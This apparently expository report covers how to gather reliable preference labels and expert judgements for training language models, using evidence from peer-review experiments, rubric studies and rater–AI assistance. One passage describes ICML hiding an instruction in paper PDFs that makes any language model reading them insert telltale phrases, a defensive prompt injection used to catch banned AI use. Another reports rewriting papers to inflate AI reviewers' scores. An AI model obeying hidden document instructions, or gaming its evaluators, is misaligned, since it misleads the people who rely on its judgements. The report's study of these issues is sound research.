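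This can be converted into a rater accuracy. When one reviewer compares two papers, their leniency cancels out, which is an advantage of preference labels over scores. Their preference then depends on the difference in quality and an equally variable difference in personal view. If both differences follow a normal distribution, the reviewer prefers the better of two randomly chosen papers 75% of the time, where "better" means better in the eyes of reviewers on average. By the squared formula, such a judgement carries a quarter of the signal of a perfect one. Developers who expect 90% accuracy from their experts on open-ended work may be too optimistic.

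Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often the papers had since been cited. Citations did not correlate with reviewers' scores among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the pattern suggests that reviewers can recognise weak work but struggle to rank good work, much as raters struggle with close pairs.

Evidence is mixed on whether busier reviewers disagree more. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, assume that they do and support the assumption with estimates from ICLR scores. In their model, doubling the random error in reviews lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 22%. Wei and colleagues likewise find that ICLR reviewers' scores have spread further apart as submissions have grown. But ICLR changed its review form over those years, which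 may have affected the scores. In the two NeurIPS experiments, committees disagreed about as often in 2021 as in 2014, although the conference had about five times as many submissions.

When reviewers disagreed at NeurIPS 2025, the organisers looked for agreement between the area chair and a more senior colleague rather than simply averaging the scores. Many area chairs successfully defended papers that reviewers had marked down. Others found serious flaws that every reviewer had missed, and the organisers then rejected those papers despite their high scores. Teams that collect preference data usually have no one in the area chair's role.

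### Errors that qualified reviewers miss

The most direct evidence of how often reviewers notice that a paper is wrong comes from medicine, where researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers found. Agreement between committees doesn't measure this. In a test that Fiona Godlee and colleagues published in 1998, reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses planted in a paper.

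Sara Schroter and colleagues used the same approach to measure the effect of training, in a trial they reported in 2004 and 2008. They randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a training workshop, a self-taught package or no training, and sent each reviewer three papers over time, each with nine major errors. On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors, or 29%. On the second, trained reviewers found about three and untrained reviewers found 2.1. By the third paper, about six months later, the benefit was no longer apparent.

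These were established reviewers, so experience evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will notice an error. A single short course doesn't help much either. Stelmakh and colleagues' mentoring seems more promising because it continued throughout the reviewing period and responded to faults in the novices' drafts, but nobody has tested whether it helps reviewers find planted errors.

Reviewers were better at judging whether to reject a paper than at finding its errors. After training, 84–92% of reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, as did 76% of untrained reviewers, who had found only about two of its nine major errors. One serious flaw is enough to reject a paper. Similarly, a rater can pick the better of two answers without finding every error in the other, provided the errors they do find are in the worse answer. If an answer has only one serious error, as a good model's answers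 often do, missing it is more likely to change the label.

Software may be a cheaper way to coach reviewers. In 2025, ICLR tested an AI system that commented on reviewers' drafts. Wei and colleagues report that 26.6% of the reviewers who got comments revised their reviews, often making them more substantial. Planting errors in papers could test whether the revised reviews were also more often correct.

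### Whether quality has fallen

If new reviewers were much worse judges than existing ones, reviews should have gotten worse as conferences grew, and many researchers believe they have. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025) assume this decline in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* and attribute it mainly to the surge in submissions.

Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, tested this belief. They generally sampled 1,000 reviews from each year of ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for conferences on language technology. They then combined six measures of how useful a review is:

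- its length
- how many separate points it makes
- how many requests it makes of the authors
- how often it refers to a specific part of the paper
- a language model's score for how easily authors could act on the criticisms
- a language model's score for how clearly the criticisms relate to the paper

Neither the median score nor the scores of the worst tenth of reviews declined consistently at any of the three. The combined measure matched human judgement fairly well, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.8. The lowest-scoring review in the sample read only "I will add it tomorrow".

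NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review release mostly reviews of accepted papers, and these reviews may be better than average. ICLR publishes all its reviews, so its results are the most trustworthy, and they don't show a decline either. But all six measures describe how a review is written, so a review with specific, actionable criticisms could score very well even if those criticisms were wrong. Language models are also good at writing long, well-organised reviews, so growing use of them could have kept scores up while reviewers' own judgement got worse.

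Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest a reason why people might perceive a decline in review quality that hasn't happened. If the share of bad reviews stays the same and submissions more than double, as they did at NeurIPS between 2020 and 2025, more than twice as many authors receive a bad review. The study makes a collapse in effort unlikely, but it can't show whether the wider pool of reviewers reaches worse verdicts.

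### Reviewers who hand the work to AI

Some reviewers now leave the judging to AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied all 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, of which a detector had labelled 15,899, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Not all of these broke the rules, because ICLR let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

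*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) gives a firmer count of reviewers who broke a promise not to use language models. ICML 2026 had one policy that banned language models and another that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews, and it applied the ban only to reviewers who had said they would accept it. The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling language models to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. A person wouldn't see the instruction, but a language model would read it. This caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

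ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. The 795 reviews were about 1% of the conference's total, but the ban covered only some reviewers, so the share among those it covered must be higher. Agarwal and colleagues also say that the method may catch only the most careless cases, where someone gives the whole file to a model and copies its output. Only 51 of the 506 reviewers had done this in more than half of their reviews. Most apparently took the shortcut only occasionally, so a developer who checks only a few of each rater's labels could easily miss it.

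These researchers had chosen the rule and had their own papers at stake. A paid rater with a quota has less to lose. Developers could hide similar instructions in the text that raters see, though raters who learn of the trick can remove them. Giving people only work they can do may help more. Bogner and Verdecchia cite an analysis of earlier conferences, which found that AI-assisted reviews came more often from reviewers who had low confidence and were close to the deadline.

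AI-written reviews aren't necessarily bad. The AAAI conference gave its 2026 authors and reviewers AI-written reviews alongside human ones and surveyed them about both. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought they were more likely to contain technical errors of their own and to overemphasize minor problems.

The greater danger for a pool of judges is that their opinions stop being independent. Baumann and colleagues had two AI systems, based on GPT-5.1 and Claude, review 60 ICLR papers. The systems' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores, so most of what they agreed on was not reflected in the human scores. They also reused stock questions. One phrase beginning "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews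 appeared in fewer than 1%. If ten raters secretly consult the same chatbot, a developer may learn little more from them than from a single rater.

Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI-written reviews at the real ICLR conference predicted which papers were accepted. In a pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted one had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in judgement between human and AI reviewers. Most of these papers are likely to have had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is steadier than a single score. The meta-reviewers also based their decisions partly on the human reviews.

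NeurIPS has designed an experiment that could give clearer evidence about reviews people write with a language model's help. Consenting reviewers use a model under different conditions, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each came from.

### What a developer can copy

The trial review is the easiest part of the ICML experiment to adopt. Stelmakh and colleagues needed 134 trials to find 52 reviewers, or about 2.6 trials per reviewer. If each trial costs $40 in pay, that is roughly $100 per rater, plus the time of someone qualified to mark the trials. ICML's organisers spent two to four days of one person's time on the whole selection, and the manuscripts' authors did much of the marking unpaid because they wanted the comments. A developer has no such volunteers, but it can use gold questions for part of the trial. This would also correct the experiment's main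 weakness, because the developer would select for right answers as well as good prose.

Matching reviewers to papers close to their expertise and keeping their workload light probably matter at least as much as training. Bogner and Verdecchia asked 120 software-engineering researchers what most often kept them from writing better reviews. Workload was mentioned most, 110 times, and 64 people said that the papers were too far from their expertise. Only two blamed a lack of experience and tutoring in reviewing. But most respondents were tenured, so the survey is weak evidence of what beginners need. Respondents may also be poor judges of their own shortcomings, since 103 of them rated their own reviews as high or very high in quality, but only 29 said that of the reviews they received.

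ICML's matching of novices to papers is harder to copy when people are paid. The novices reviewed papers they had asked for, and they had little reason to ask for papers that didn't interest them. A rater paid by the task would earn more by choosing the quickest tasks. Even among volunteers, NeurIPS now relies less on reviewers' stated preferences, because some people had used them to get assigned their friends' papers. A developer could instead assign work by each rater's score on gold questions in that subject. A lighter load also requires more people, and cutting each person's work from 5.4 papers to three takes 1.8 times as many.

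Volunteer reviewers also have different reasons to be careful than paid raters do. The ICML novices were competing for a recognised role in their own profession. Conferences can also punish negligent reviewers by rejecting their papers. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, rejected 19 papers for this reason in 2025, and NeurIPS rejected 11. A rating company can only offer a bonus or end a contract, which may make raters more attentive but not more expert.

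A reviewer's written reasons may be the most valuable part of a review, and a preference label leaves them out. Suppose each reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing a particular error, as in the *BMJ* trial, and three of them read the paper independently. There is a 64% chance that at least one will mention the error, and a competent meta-reviewer can then check it. But if the three only vote, and those who miss the error prefer the flawed work, the majority will be right just 20% of the time. A developer that asks raters to point to the decisive error, and has someone check their answers, gets some of this benefit from raters who notice the error but would be outvoted.

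The value of discussion is less certain. It lets one well-informed reviewer persuade the others, but it can also lead people to give in because they are tired of arguing. The chairs of NeurIPS 2025 noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or critical when they talked privately to the area chair. Raters who must agree on a label could give in for the same reason, so a developer should record each person's judgement before discussion begins.

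Reviewers' mistakes also do less damage than raters'. If reviewers overrate confident writing, a conference accepts some papers it shouldn't, but other researchers can still find the faults. A reward model trained on the same judgements would push a language model towards confident writing in every answer, including answers that nobody checks. Authors have rarely been able to exploit reviewers' weaknesses so systematically, but this may be changing for reviews written by AI. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper and its AI-written review, and told it to rewrite the paper without doing any new science. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points.

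## Dividing the work between experts and other raters

Even a developer that recruits and trains its raters well will usually have more pairs of answers to judge than its experts have time for. Suppose it has 10,000 pairs and can get expert judgements on 400. It could give the experts the pairs in their subjects, or the pairs that other raters probably got wrong. The experts could also write criteria for others to apply, or label a random sample to measure how accurate the other raters are. The best choice depends largely on whether the developer can tell in advance where non-experts will go wrong.

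### Matching pairs to raters

Because a rater's accuracy depends on the subject, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let each rater's slope in the Bradley–Terry formula vary from pair to pair. They simulated four teachers (their word for raters), each an expert on a different region of a control task. The software learned from the teachers' preferences either to balance a pole on a cart or to make a two-legged figure walk. A perfect score on both tasks is 1,000:

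| Teacher asked about each pair | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 396 | 259 |
| The one who knows most about that pair | 756 | 890 |

Asking the right teacher clearly helped with walking, but pole-balancing scores varied so much between the five runs that the gain there was only about 1.7 standard errors.

In the simulation, the software had exact information about how much each teacher knew about each pair. A real developer has to estimate this, perhaps by using questions with known answers in each subject. Some pairs in the simulation also had no competent judge, because the two behaviours belonged to different teachers' regions. Two answers to one prompt are usually about the same subject, but a question about the tax treatment of a medical patent may need two experts who each check part of the answer.

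A less accurate rater can be more informative than a near-perfect one. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing the rater whose answer should bring the estimated quality scores closest to the true ones. Suppose A is better than B, but the developer doesn't know whether the gap in quality is 0.1 or 1. A near-perfect rater picks A either way. A rater with a slope of 1, where slope measures how sharply accuracy rises with the gap, picks A 52% of the time if the gap is 0.1 and 73% of the time if it is 1, so the developer can infer the gap from repeated answers. This works only if the developer already knows the rater's slope and the rater's mistakes are random. An expert can also convey the gap more directly by marking A as "much better".

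*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also lets the system decide when to ask. In the paper's simulation, a system recommends conferences to a student and learns which kinds of paper are relevant by consulting three professors, who range from a pure guesser to one who is almost always right. The system learned the papers' relevance much more accurately when it could choose the professor. When it got a professor at random, it typically failed to find the best conference. The system also beat a simpler method that collects all its feedback at the start, but this is weak evidence that the system is better, because the simpler method was given the middle professor, who is right at most 52% of the time when the relevance scores are 8, 5 and 1.

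Raters can also improve with practice. *From Novice to Expert* (2026) models this and proves that with a large enough budget, it is nearly optimal to give all the work to whoever will eventually perform best for the price. With a small budget, a novice may never do enough work to justify the cost of training them.

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, divided real pairs between people and an AI rater. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of human and AI labels, then used it to search for a good mixture. Reward models trained on the resulting mixture scored higher on a standard test than those trained on only human or only AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or moderately sensitive. However, the router learns from test scores, so it can learn to send specialised pairs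 to people only if labelling those pairs correctly raises the score.

A simpler rule is to send experts to topics that the existing training data barely covers. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) steered their collection of expert data this way in *Thomson*, a report on a model for legal, tax and journalistic work. The rule doesn't require guessing which labels are wrong, so it can bring experts to subjects where everyone else is confidently mistaken. But a topic can also be rare in the data because few users ask about it.

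### How much to spend on cheap labels

The price of a unit of signal tells a developer which kind of rater is better value, but a mixture can beat either kind alone. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, split fixed budgets between accurate labels and cheap ones at a tenth of the price. The cheap labels came from a small language model. A larger model, Llama-3-8B, trained first on the cheap labels and then on the accurate ones:

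| Budget, in accurate labels | Best share of labels that are cheap | Share of money this spends on cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | about half | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 4% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 0% | 87% |

On a very small budget, cheap labels at least teach the model what the task is. Once the developer can afford around a thousand accurate labels, cheap ones are hardly worth buying. If each of the 10,000 non-expert labels in the opening example cost a tenth as much as an expert label, the same money would have bought 1,000 more expert labels, and this table suggests that would have been the better purchase. But if no more experts are available, cheap labels are all the remaining money can buy.

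These were yes-or-no questions about everyday knowledge and reading, and the larger model could already answer most of them once training had shown it what to do. Larger models needed fewer labels to learn this. GPT-4o mini reached about 92% on a broad test of academic subjects after a handful of examples. This is a reason to favour accurate labels over more labels as models grow, at least for things the model already knows.

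*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives similar evidence from real preference data. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small, carefully labelled set hardly improved the reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. Each human-labelled pair cost an estimated $0.10–0.70, so checking need not be expensive for ordinary subjects.

### Correcting the labels most likely to be wrong

Instead of splitting the pairs in advance, a developer can have a cheap rater label all of them and ask experts to fix the mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this with an AI model as the cheap rater. Their loop runs on a random quarter of the dataset:

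1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. The developer then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
3. At the very bottom of the ranking, where the reward model strongly disagrees, the developer reverses the labels without asking anyone. People label the pairs next to these, 4% of the quarter in each round.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels that the old reward model agreed with most. The doubtful pairs in between are left for later rounds.
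5. After several rounds, the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With 7% of a set of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then trained language models with DPO and counted how often each beat the same model before this training:

| Labels used | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
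|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on 6–7% of pairs at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with human labels on 6–7% of pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the pairs well evidently mattered more than having some human labels. How the loop used the labels also mattered. When it neither gave human labels extra weight nor filtered the AI ones, five rounds raised accuracy on HH-RLHF by less than a point, compared with almost 13 points for the full method.

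But the human corrections in this experiment were simulated. The researchers trained a reward model on the datasets' existing human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summaries. They then used the altered labels as both the human corrections and the right answers. The altered labels probably contained fewer mistakes, since models trained on them did better. However, they also agreed with a reward model by construction, which makes them easier for another reward model to learn than real people's labels would be. The 6–7% figure is therefore likely to be optimistic. Even 6% of HH-RLHF is about 9,700 labels, far more than an expert budget of 400.

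The datasets are a bigger problem for anyone short of experts. They contain everyday conversations and summaries, on which GPT-4o was already right about three-quarters of the time. The loop finds mistakes that conflict with what a model learned from the other labels. If the AI rater consistently prefers polished answers with wrong doses, the reward model learns to prefer them too, and those pairs go to the top of the ranking, where people check fewer than one in a thousand. If the AI rater labelled a few of these pairs correctly, those labels now conflict with the rest, and the loop may reverse them automatically. For specialised work, a developer should have an expert check a random sample from the top of the ranking and should not reverse any label that nobody has checked.

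Disagreement between raters can also be used to choose which items go to experts, but it has a similar weakness. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, three AI raters labelled pairs of corrections. Four people then judged 50 pairs on which the AI raters were unanimous and 50 on which they split 2–1. The people reached a consensus on 62% of the unanimous pairs and 38% of the split ones. The AI label matched that consensus on 77.4% of the unanimous pairs that had one and 57.9% of the split pairs that did (24 of 31 and 11 of 19, calculated from the percentages). A developer who sends only split pairs to experts would therefore use much of the experts' time on pairs that people can't agree on either. The experts would also never see the unanimous pairs, where the AI label was wrong in almost a quarter of the cases on which people agreed.

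*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks a crowd about whatever the model is least certain of. This is a reasonable way to choose pairs, but it also can't find mistakes the model makes confidently. When Mallen and Belrose chose their accurate labels by uncertainty, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% at the 257-label budget and did not change at the others.

### Having experts write the criteria

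A list of criteria for a prompt, usually called a rubric, can score every answer that any model gives to that prompt, while a preference label covers only one pair of answers. A rubric also stays useful for longer, because a label is most useful for the model that wrote the answers.

For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, physicians wrote the rubrics and a language model applies them. In one conversation, a user asks whether a friend who has a swollen throat and trouble breathing after eating peanuts should take over-the-counter medicine. Two models' answers recommended calling an ambulance at once and using an adrenaline injector if there was one. A layperson might have been happy with either answer, but they scored only 0.21 and 0.34 out of 1 on the physicians' criteria.

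Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) quote this example in *Rubricon*, their paper on generating rubrics automatically. Each of their criteria is a pass-or-fail statement with a weight of 5, 3 or 1. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it passes divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For example, an answer that passes criteria worth 5 and 1 but fails one worth 3 scores 6/9, or 67%. A developer can use the scores directly as rewards or turn them into preference labels.

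Good criteria make a large difference to whoever applies them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 difficult pairs, in many of which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote two to ten criteria per prompt without seeing the answers. AI judges then chose between the answers with no criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, or with the human ones:

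| AI judge | No criteria | Own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Most of the improvement from human criteria comes from the first few. Another judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0% with its own full list and 85.3% with eight human criteria. An expert with little time should therefore write a few essential criteria for many prompts rather than a complete list for a few.

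In one prompt, a user asks for code that converts every possible SQL database query to another format, which isn't feasible. The human-written criteria required an acknowledgement of this. The judge model's own criteria left that out and required particular software libraries, so the model favoured an answer written as if it could handle every query. The answer pairs were chosen to be misleading, and most of the prompts are general, so the gap of 22–28 points may differ on ordinary or highly specialised work. These judges are also no longer the strongest models.

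Even with good criteria, the judges got about one pair in six wrong. Some chose an answer because it explained things better, even after noting that it failed an essential requirement. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking which criteria an answer must meet, which an expert could do easily.

People who lack expertise have trouble applying criteria too. Tkachenko and colleagues had non-experts re-judge 367 criteria from ProfBench, a test of professional work. The non-experts agreed with the experts on 64.0% of the criteria (kappa 0.28), while GPT-5 mini agreed on 72.5% (kappa 0.46). If the experts were right, each of the model's judgements carried about 2.6 times as much signal as a non-expert's. This is a serious problem for any plan in which experts write the rubrics and cheaper raters apply them.

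The way experts write criteria may be part of the cause. Only someone who knows a company's operating margin can apply the criterion "states the company's operating margin correctly", but anyone can check "states that the operating margin was 14%". *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which generates rubrics for financial research, found that rival methods named most of the experts' criteria but left out the values. Including the values takes the expert little effort and lets a non-expert do the checking.

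Even with a rubric, scores depend on the judge. When three AI judges applied the same physicians' criteria to the same answers from one of Tkachenko and colleagues' models, the average scores were 0.74, 0.68 and 0.57. All three judges ranked that model above the other model, so the scores were good enough for comparing models but not for deciding whether one is safe. Rubrics can also bring AI judges' scores closer to experts' scores. In *iRULER* (2026), an AI grader's agreement with two writing tutors was 0.88 on a kappa-type scale when the grader had a rubric and 0.76 when it didn't.

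If models could also write the rubrics, experts would only have to review them. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, calls expert rubrics the bottleneck and reports that generated ones have so far fallen short. Rubrics from Tkachenko and colleagues' method match expert rubrics' rankings of answers better than those from earlier methods, but the correlations are still only 0.39–0.52. The method drops a criterion if a weaker model passes it clearly more often than a stronger one. This is a sensible way to find bad criteria, but it would also drop good ones that catch errors stronger models make more often, such as answering confidently when the question lacks essential facts.

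Matching an expert's list of criteria may not be the right goal. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), further training made a rubric generator's criteria less like the experts', but they predicted people's preferences almost as well. Two different lists can separate the same pair of answers. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes a more direct test from earlier work, which checks whether a rubric scores a medical answer above a copy of it with one planted clinical error. A developer could also run this test on expert rubrics.

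A model trained with a rubric as its reward learns to meet the listed criteria and may neglect everything else. Tkachenko and colleagues look for gaps in the rubric by having a model write bad answers that it might miss, and then add criteria for their faults. An expert could do the same during training by reading a few of the highest-scoring answers and noting what is still wrong with them.

### Letting raters skip

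The simplest way to save expert time is to let other raters skip the pairs they can't judge, which shows which pairs need an expert. Google withdrew this option from GlobalLogic's raters. When raters can judge only a share k of the pairs and have to guess on the rest, their labels carry a fraction k of the signal they would carry if the raters could skip. For example, if a rater judges half of 1,000 pairs with an accuracy of 0.9 and guesses on the other half, the labels are worth 160 perfect ones, compared with 320 if the rater skips the second half. The loss is greater still if raters favor the more polished response instead of guessing at random.

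Skilled raters mark answers as unfamiliar when they have the option. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two in-house annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, checked revised chatbot answers on many subjects and marked some as "unfamiliar". They also reported that they couldn't rule out new errors introduced by the revisions.

Pairs that raters skip should go to an expert. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) instead lets an AI rater mark pairs as uncertain and leaves them out of training. This gives cleaner labels, but if raters skip nearly every pharmacology pair and the developer discards them, the reward model learns almost nothing about pharmacology. Raters also need to be paid for the time they spend reading a pair before skipping it, or they will guess. Skipping only catches the gaps that raters know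 about, so it won't catch the error when a rater confidently misreads a dose.

A specialist who doesn't know the right answer to a question can sometimes rule out a wrong one instead of skipping the question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who is sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease. In the paper's protocol, each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. The developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer assigned to that specialist is right. The specialist either confirms it, which settles the question, or rules it out.

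The "no" answers are enough to measure a model's accuracy. If q is the share of these questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, then

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 0.9, accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. "No" answers give a less precise estimate than full answers, and at this accuracy it takes about 3.9 of them (1 + 2/0.7) to match one full answer. On 1,000 questions, specialists would say yes to about 250 and no to about 750. Together, these answers give about as much precision as 440 full answers, and no rater has to understand every field. With ten options at the same accuracy, it would take about 12 "no" answers to match one full answer.

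The method depends on specialists being right when they rule out an option. It also depends on random assignment, so a developer can't save money by asking only the most likely specialists. There must be at least three options, because when one of two answers must be better, ruling out one means choosing the other.

### Correcting an average with a few expert labels

If the developer only wants to know an overall figure, such as how often a new model beats the old one, the experts can correct the non-experts without relabelling most of the pairs. Suppose non-experts prefer the new model's answer, A, on 70% of the 10,000 pairs. The developer draws 400 pairs at random for the experts. On these, the non-experts prefer A on 71% and the experts on 58%. The non-experts therefore choose A too often by about 13 points, and the corrected figure is

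70% + (58% − 71%) = 57%

The correction is more precise than the expert labels alone if the two groups usually agree. If they disagree on 15% of the 400 pairs, non-experts chose A and experts B on 56 pairs, and the reverse happened on 4. The variance of the difference is 0.15 − 0.13², or 0.133. Dividing by 400 and adding the small uncertainty in the 70% gives

√(0.133/400 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.019

or a standard error of about 1.9 points. The 58% alone has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the developer would need nearly 700 expert labels to get it down to 1.9. If the groups disagree on 25% of pairs, the corrected figure also has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the 10,000 cheap labels have added nothing.

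Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using a small set of human labels to correct the bias of automated predictions, and the arithmetic is the same when non-experts supply the labels being corrected. Unlike a majority vote or a latent-quality model, it works even when every non-expert makes the same mistake. But it corrects only the average, so the developer learns that the non-experts chose A about 1,300 times too often without learning on which of the 10,000 pairs. A reward model trained on their labels would still learn the mistake.

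The 400 pairs have to be a random sample. If the developer chose pairs on which raters disagreed, the 13-point difference would apply only to those pairs. Unell and colleagues do choose their sample, for the related task of estimating how closely an AI judge agrees with human experts. They draw 20 random samples and measure how closely the judge agrees with other AI models on each. The experts then label the sample on which this agreement is closest to its value on the full dataset. This reduced the error of the estimate by an average of 18.7% compared with a single random sample. On one medical dataset it saved about $1,040, roughly two hours of an oncologist's time at the top rate they cite, $500 an hour. The method works less well if the AI models share mistakes that the experts don't make.

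A random expert sample can also help the developer decide how to use the rest of the expert budget. If the 400 pairs are split equally among eight subjects, each subject has 50. That is too few for a precise correction, but enough to distinguish a subject like coding, where experts and non-experts might disagree on 5% of pairs, from one like pharmacology, where they might disagree on 35%. The developer can then keep the non-experts' coding labels and send the pharmacology pairs to experts, including those on which every non-expert agreed.

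## Giving raters AI help, or letting AI rate

Experts may not have time to rate even the pairs that most need them. For the pairs they can't get to, a developer can give the other raters an AI assistant or let the AI do the rating. Raters with an assistant will usually agree with it more often, but this improves their labels only if the assistant is right or they notice when it is wrong. Each arrangement therefore needs to be tested against answers established independently of the AI.

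### Search engines and AI assistants

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human raters could use search engines and leading language models, but they could not leave the whole decision to a model. They had to search the web for tasks that involved checking facts, and have a language model run the code for programming tasks. For each pair of answers, they also had AI-written notes on what kind of task it was, what a good answer would contain and how to judge it. Rating a pair took between ten seconds and five minutes.

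The researchers later relabelled these human-verified pairs in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the originals:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Combining AI with people beat people alone by six points on objective pairs and by one point on subjective ones, as one would expect if AI mainly helps with checking facts. But the original raters had also used search engines and language models. If the AI tools misled both groups in the same way, their labels would still match. The examples in the last row came from the original raters' own labels, so they could also teach the AI those raters' tastes. These figures therefore measure agreement with an AI-assisted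 process, and 93% agreement does not mean that raters were right 93% of the time.

Another experiment comes closer to measuring accuracy. The same people labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers used each set to improve a reward model whose average benchmark score started at 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had the AI-written notes, and to 74.2 when they followed the full protocol with search and AI tools. In an earlier check, the three sets had produced reward models up to 0.6 points apart, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance, but the gain from the full protocol is too large for that.

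Some of the benchmarks use mathematics, code and science questions with known answers, so the full protocol probably did make the labels more accurate. But part of the score may reflect agreement with AI, since at least one benchmark takes its labels from GPT-4's ratings. The experiment also can't separate the effect of search from that of the AI assistants. A developer who worries about dependence on AI could start by giving raters a search engine and a way to run code, which provide evidence but leave the verdict to the raters.

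The project also used a riskier shortcut. For many objective pairs, a language model marked each answer as correct or incorrect before a rater saw it. The researchers report that this saved a great deal of time, but raters knew the AI's verdict before forming their own.

### When raters accept the assistant's verdict

Over-reliance is a rater's tendency to accept the assistant's verdict whether or not it is right. Overall accuracy can hide it. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and a rater working alone is right on 70:

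| | Right when the assistant is right (80 pairs) | Right when the assistant is wrong (20 pairs) | Total right | Agreement with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 56 | 14 | 70 | 62% |
| Rater who always accepts the verdict | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| Rater who checks the verdict | 76 | 12 | 88 | 84% |

The rater who always accepts the assistant's verdicts has gained ten points of accuracy, but the developer could have had the same labels from the assistant without paying a rater. Every other rater who accepts the verdicts will make the same 20 mistakes, so a majority vote among them can't correct any.

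A developer can detect over-reliance by testing raters on pairs with known answers and reporting the results separately for the pairs the assistant gets wrong. Raters first label each pair alone, then see the assistant's verdict and may change their label. The developer counts how often they give up a right label after wrong advice, and how often they correct a wrong label after right advice. A comparison group should get a second look without advice, because people change some labels anyway.

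If raters working alone are right 70% of the time, it takes about 60 pairs with wrong advice to show that the advice has lowered their accuracy to 50%, with a 5% chance of error either way. An assistant that errs on one pair in twenty would need 1,200 pairs to make that many mistakes, so the developer will usually have to plant some mistakes. These should stay rare, because raters who see many of them will stop trusting the assistant, and the experiment will then underestimate how much wrong advice misleads them.

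Published comparisons often lack known answers to check ratings against. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, for example, near-experts adopted an AI judge's view more readily than deep experts did, but they may have been over-relying on it or correcting real mistakes.

### Critiques that point out flaws

An AI assistant can also point out specific faults and leave the verdict to the rater. A rater who would never have noticed that a program fails on an empty list can easily test that case once a critique mentions it.

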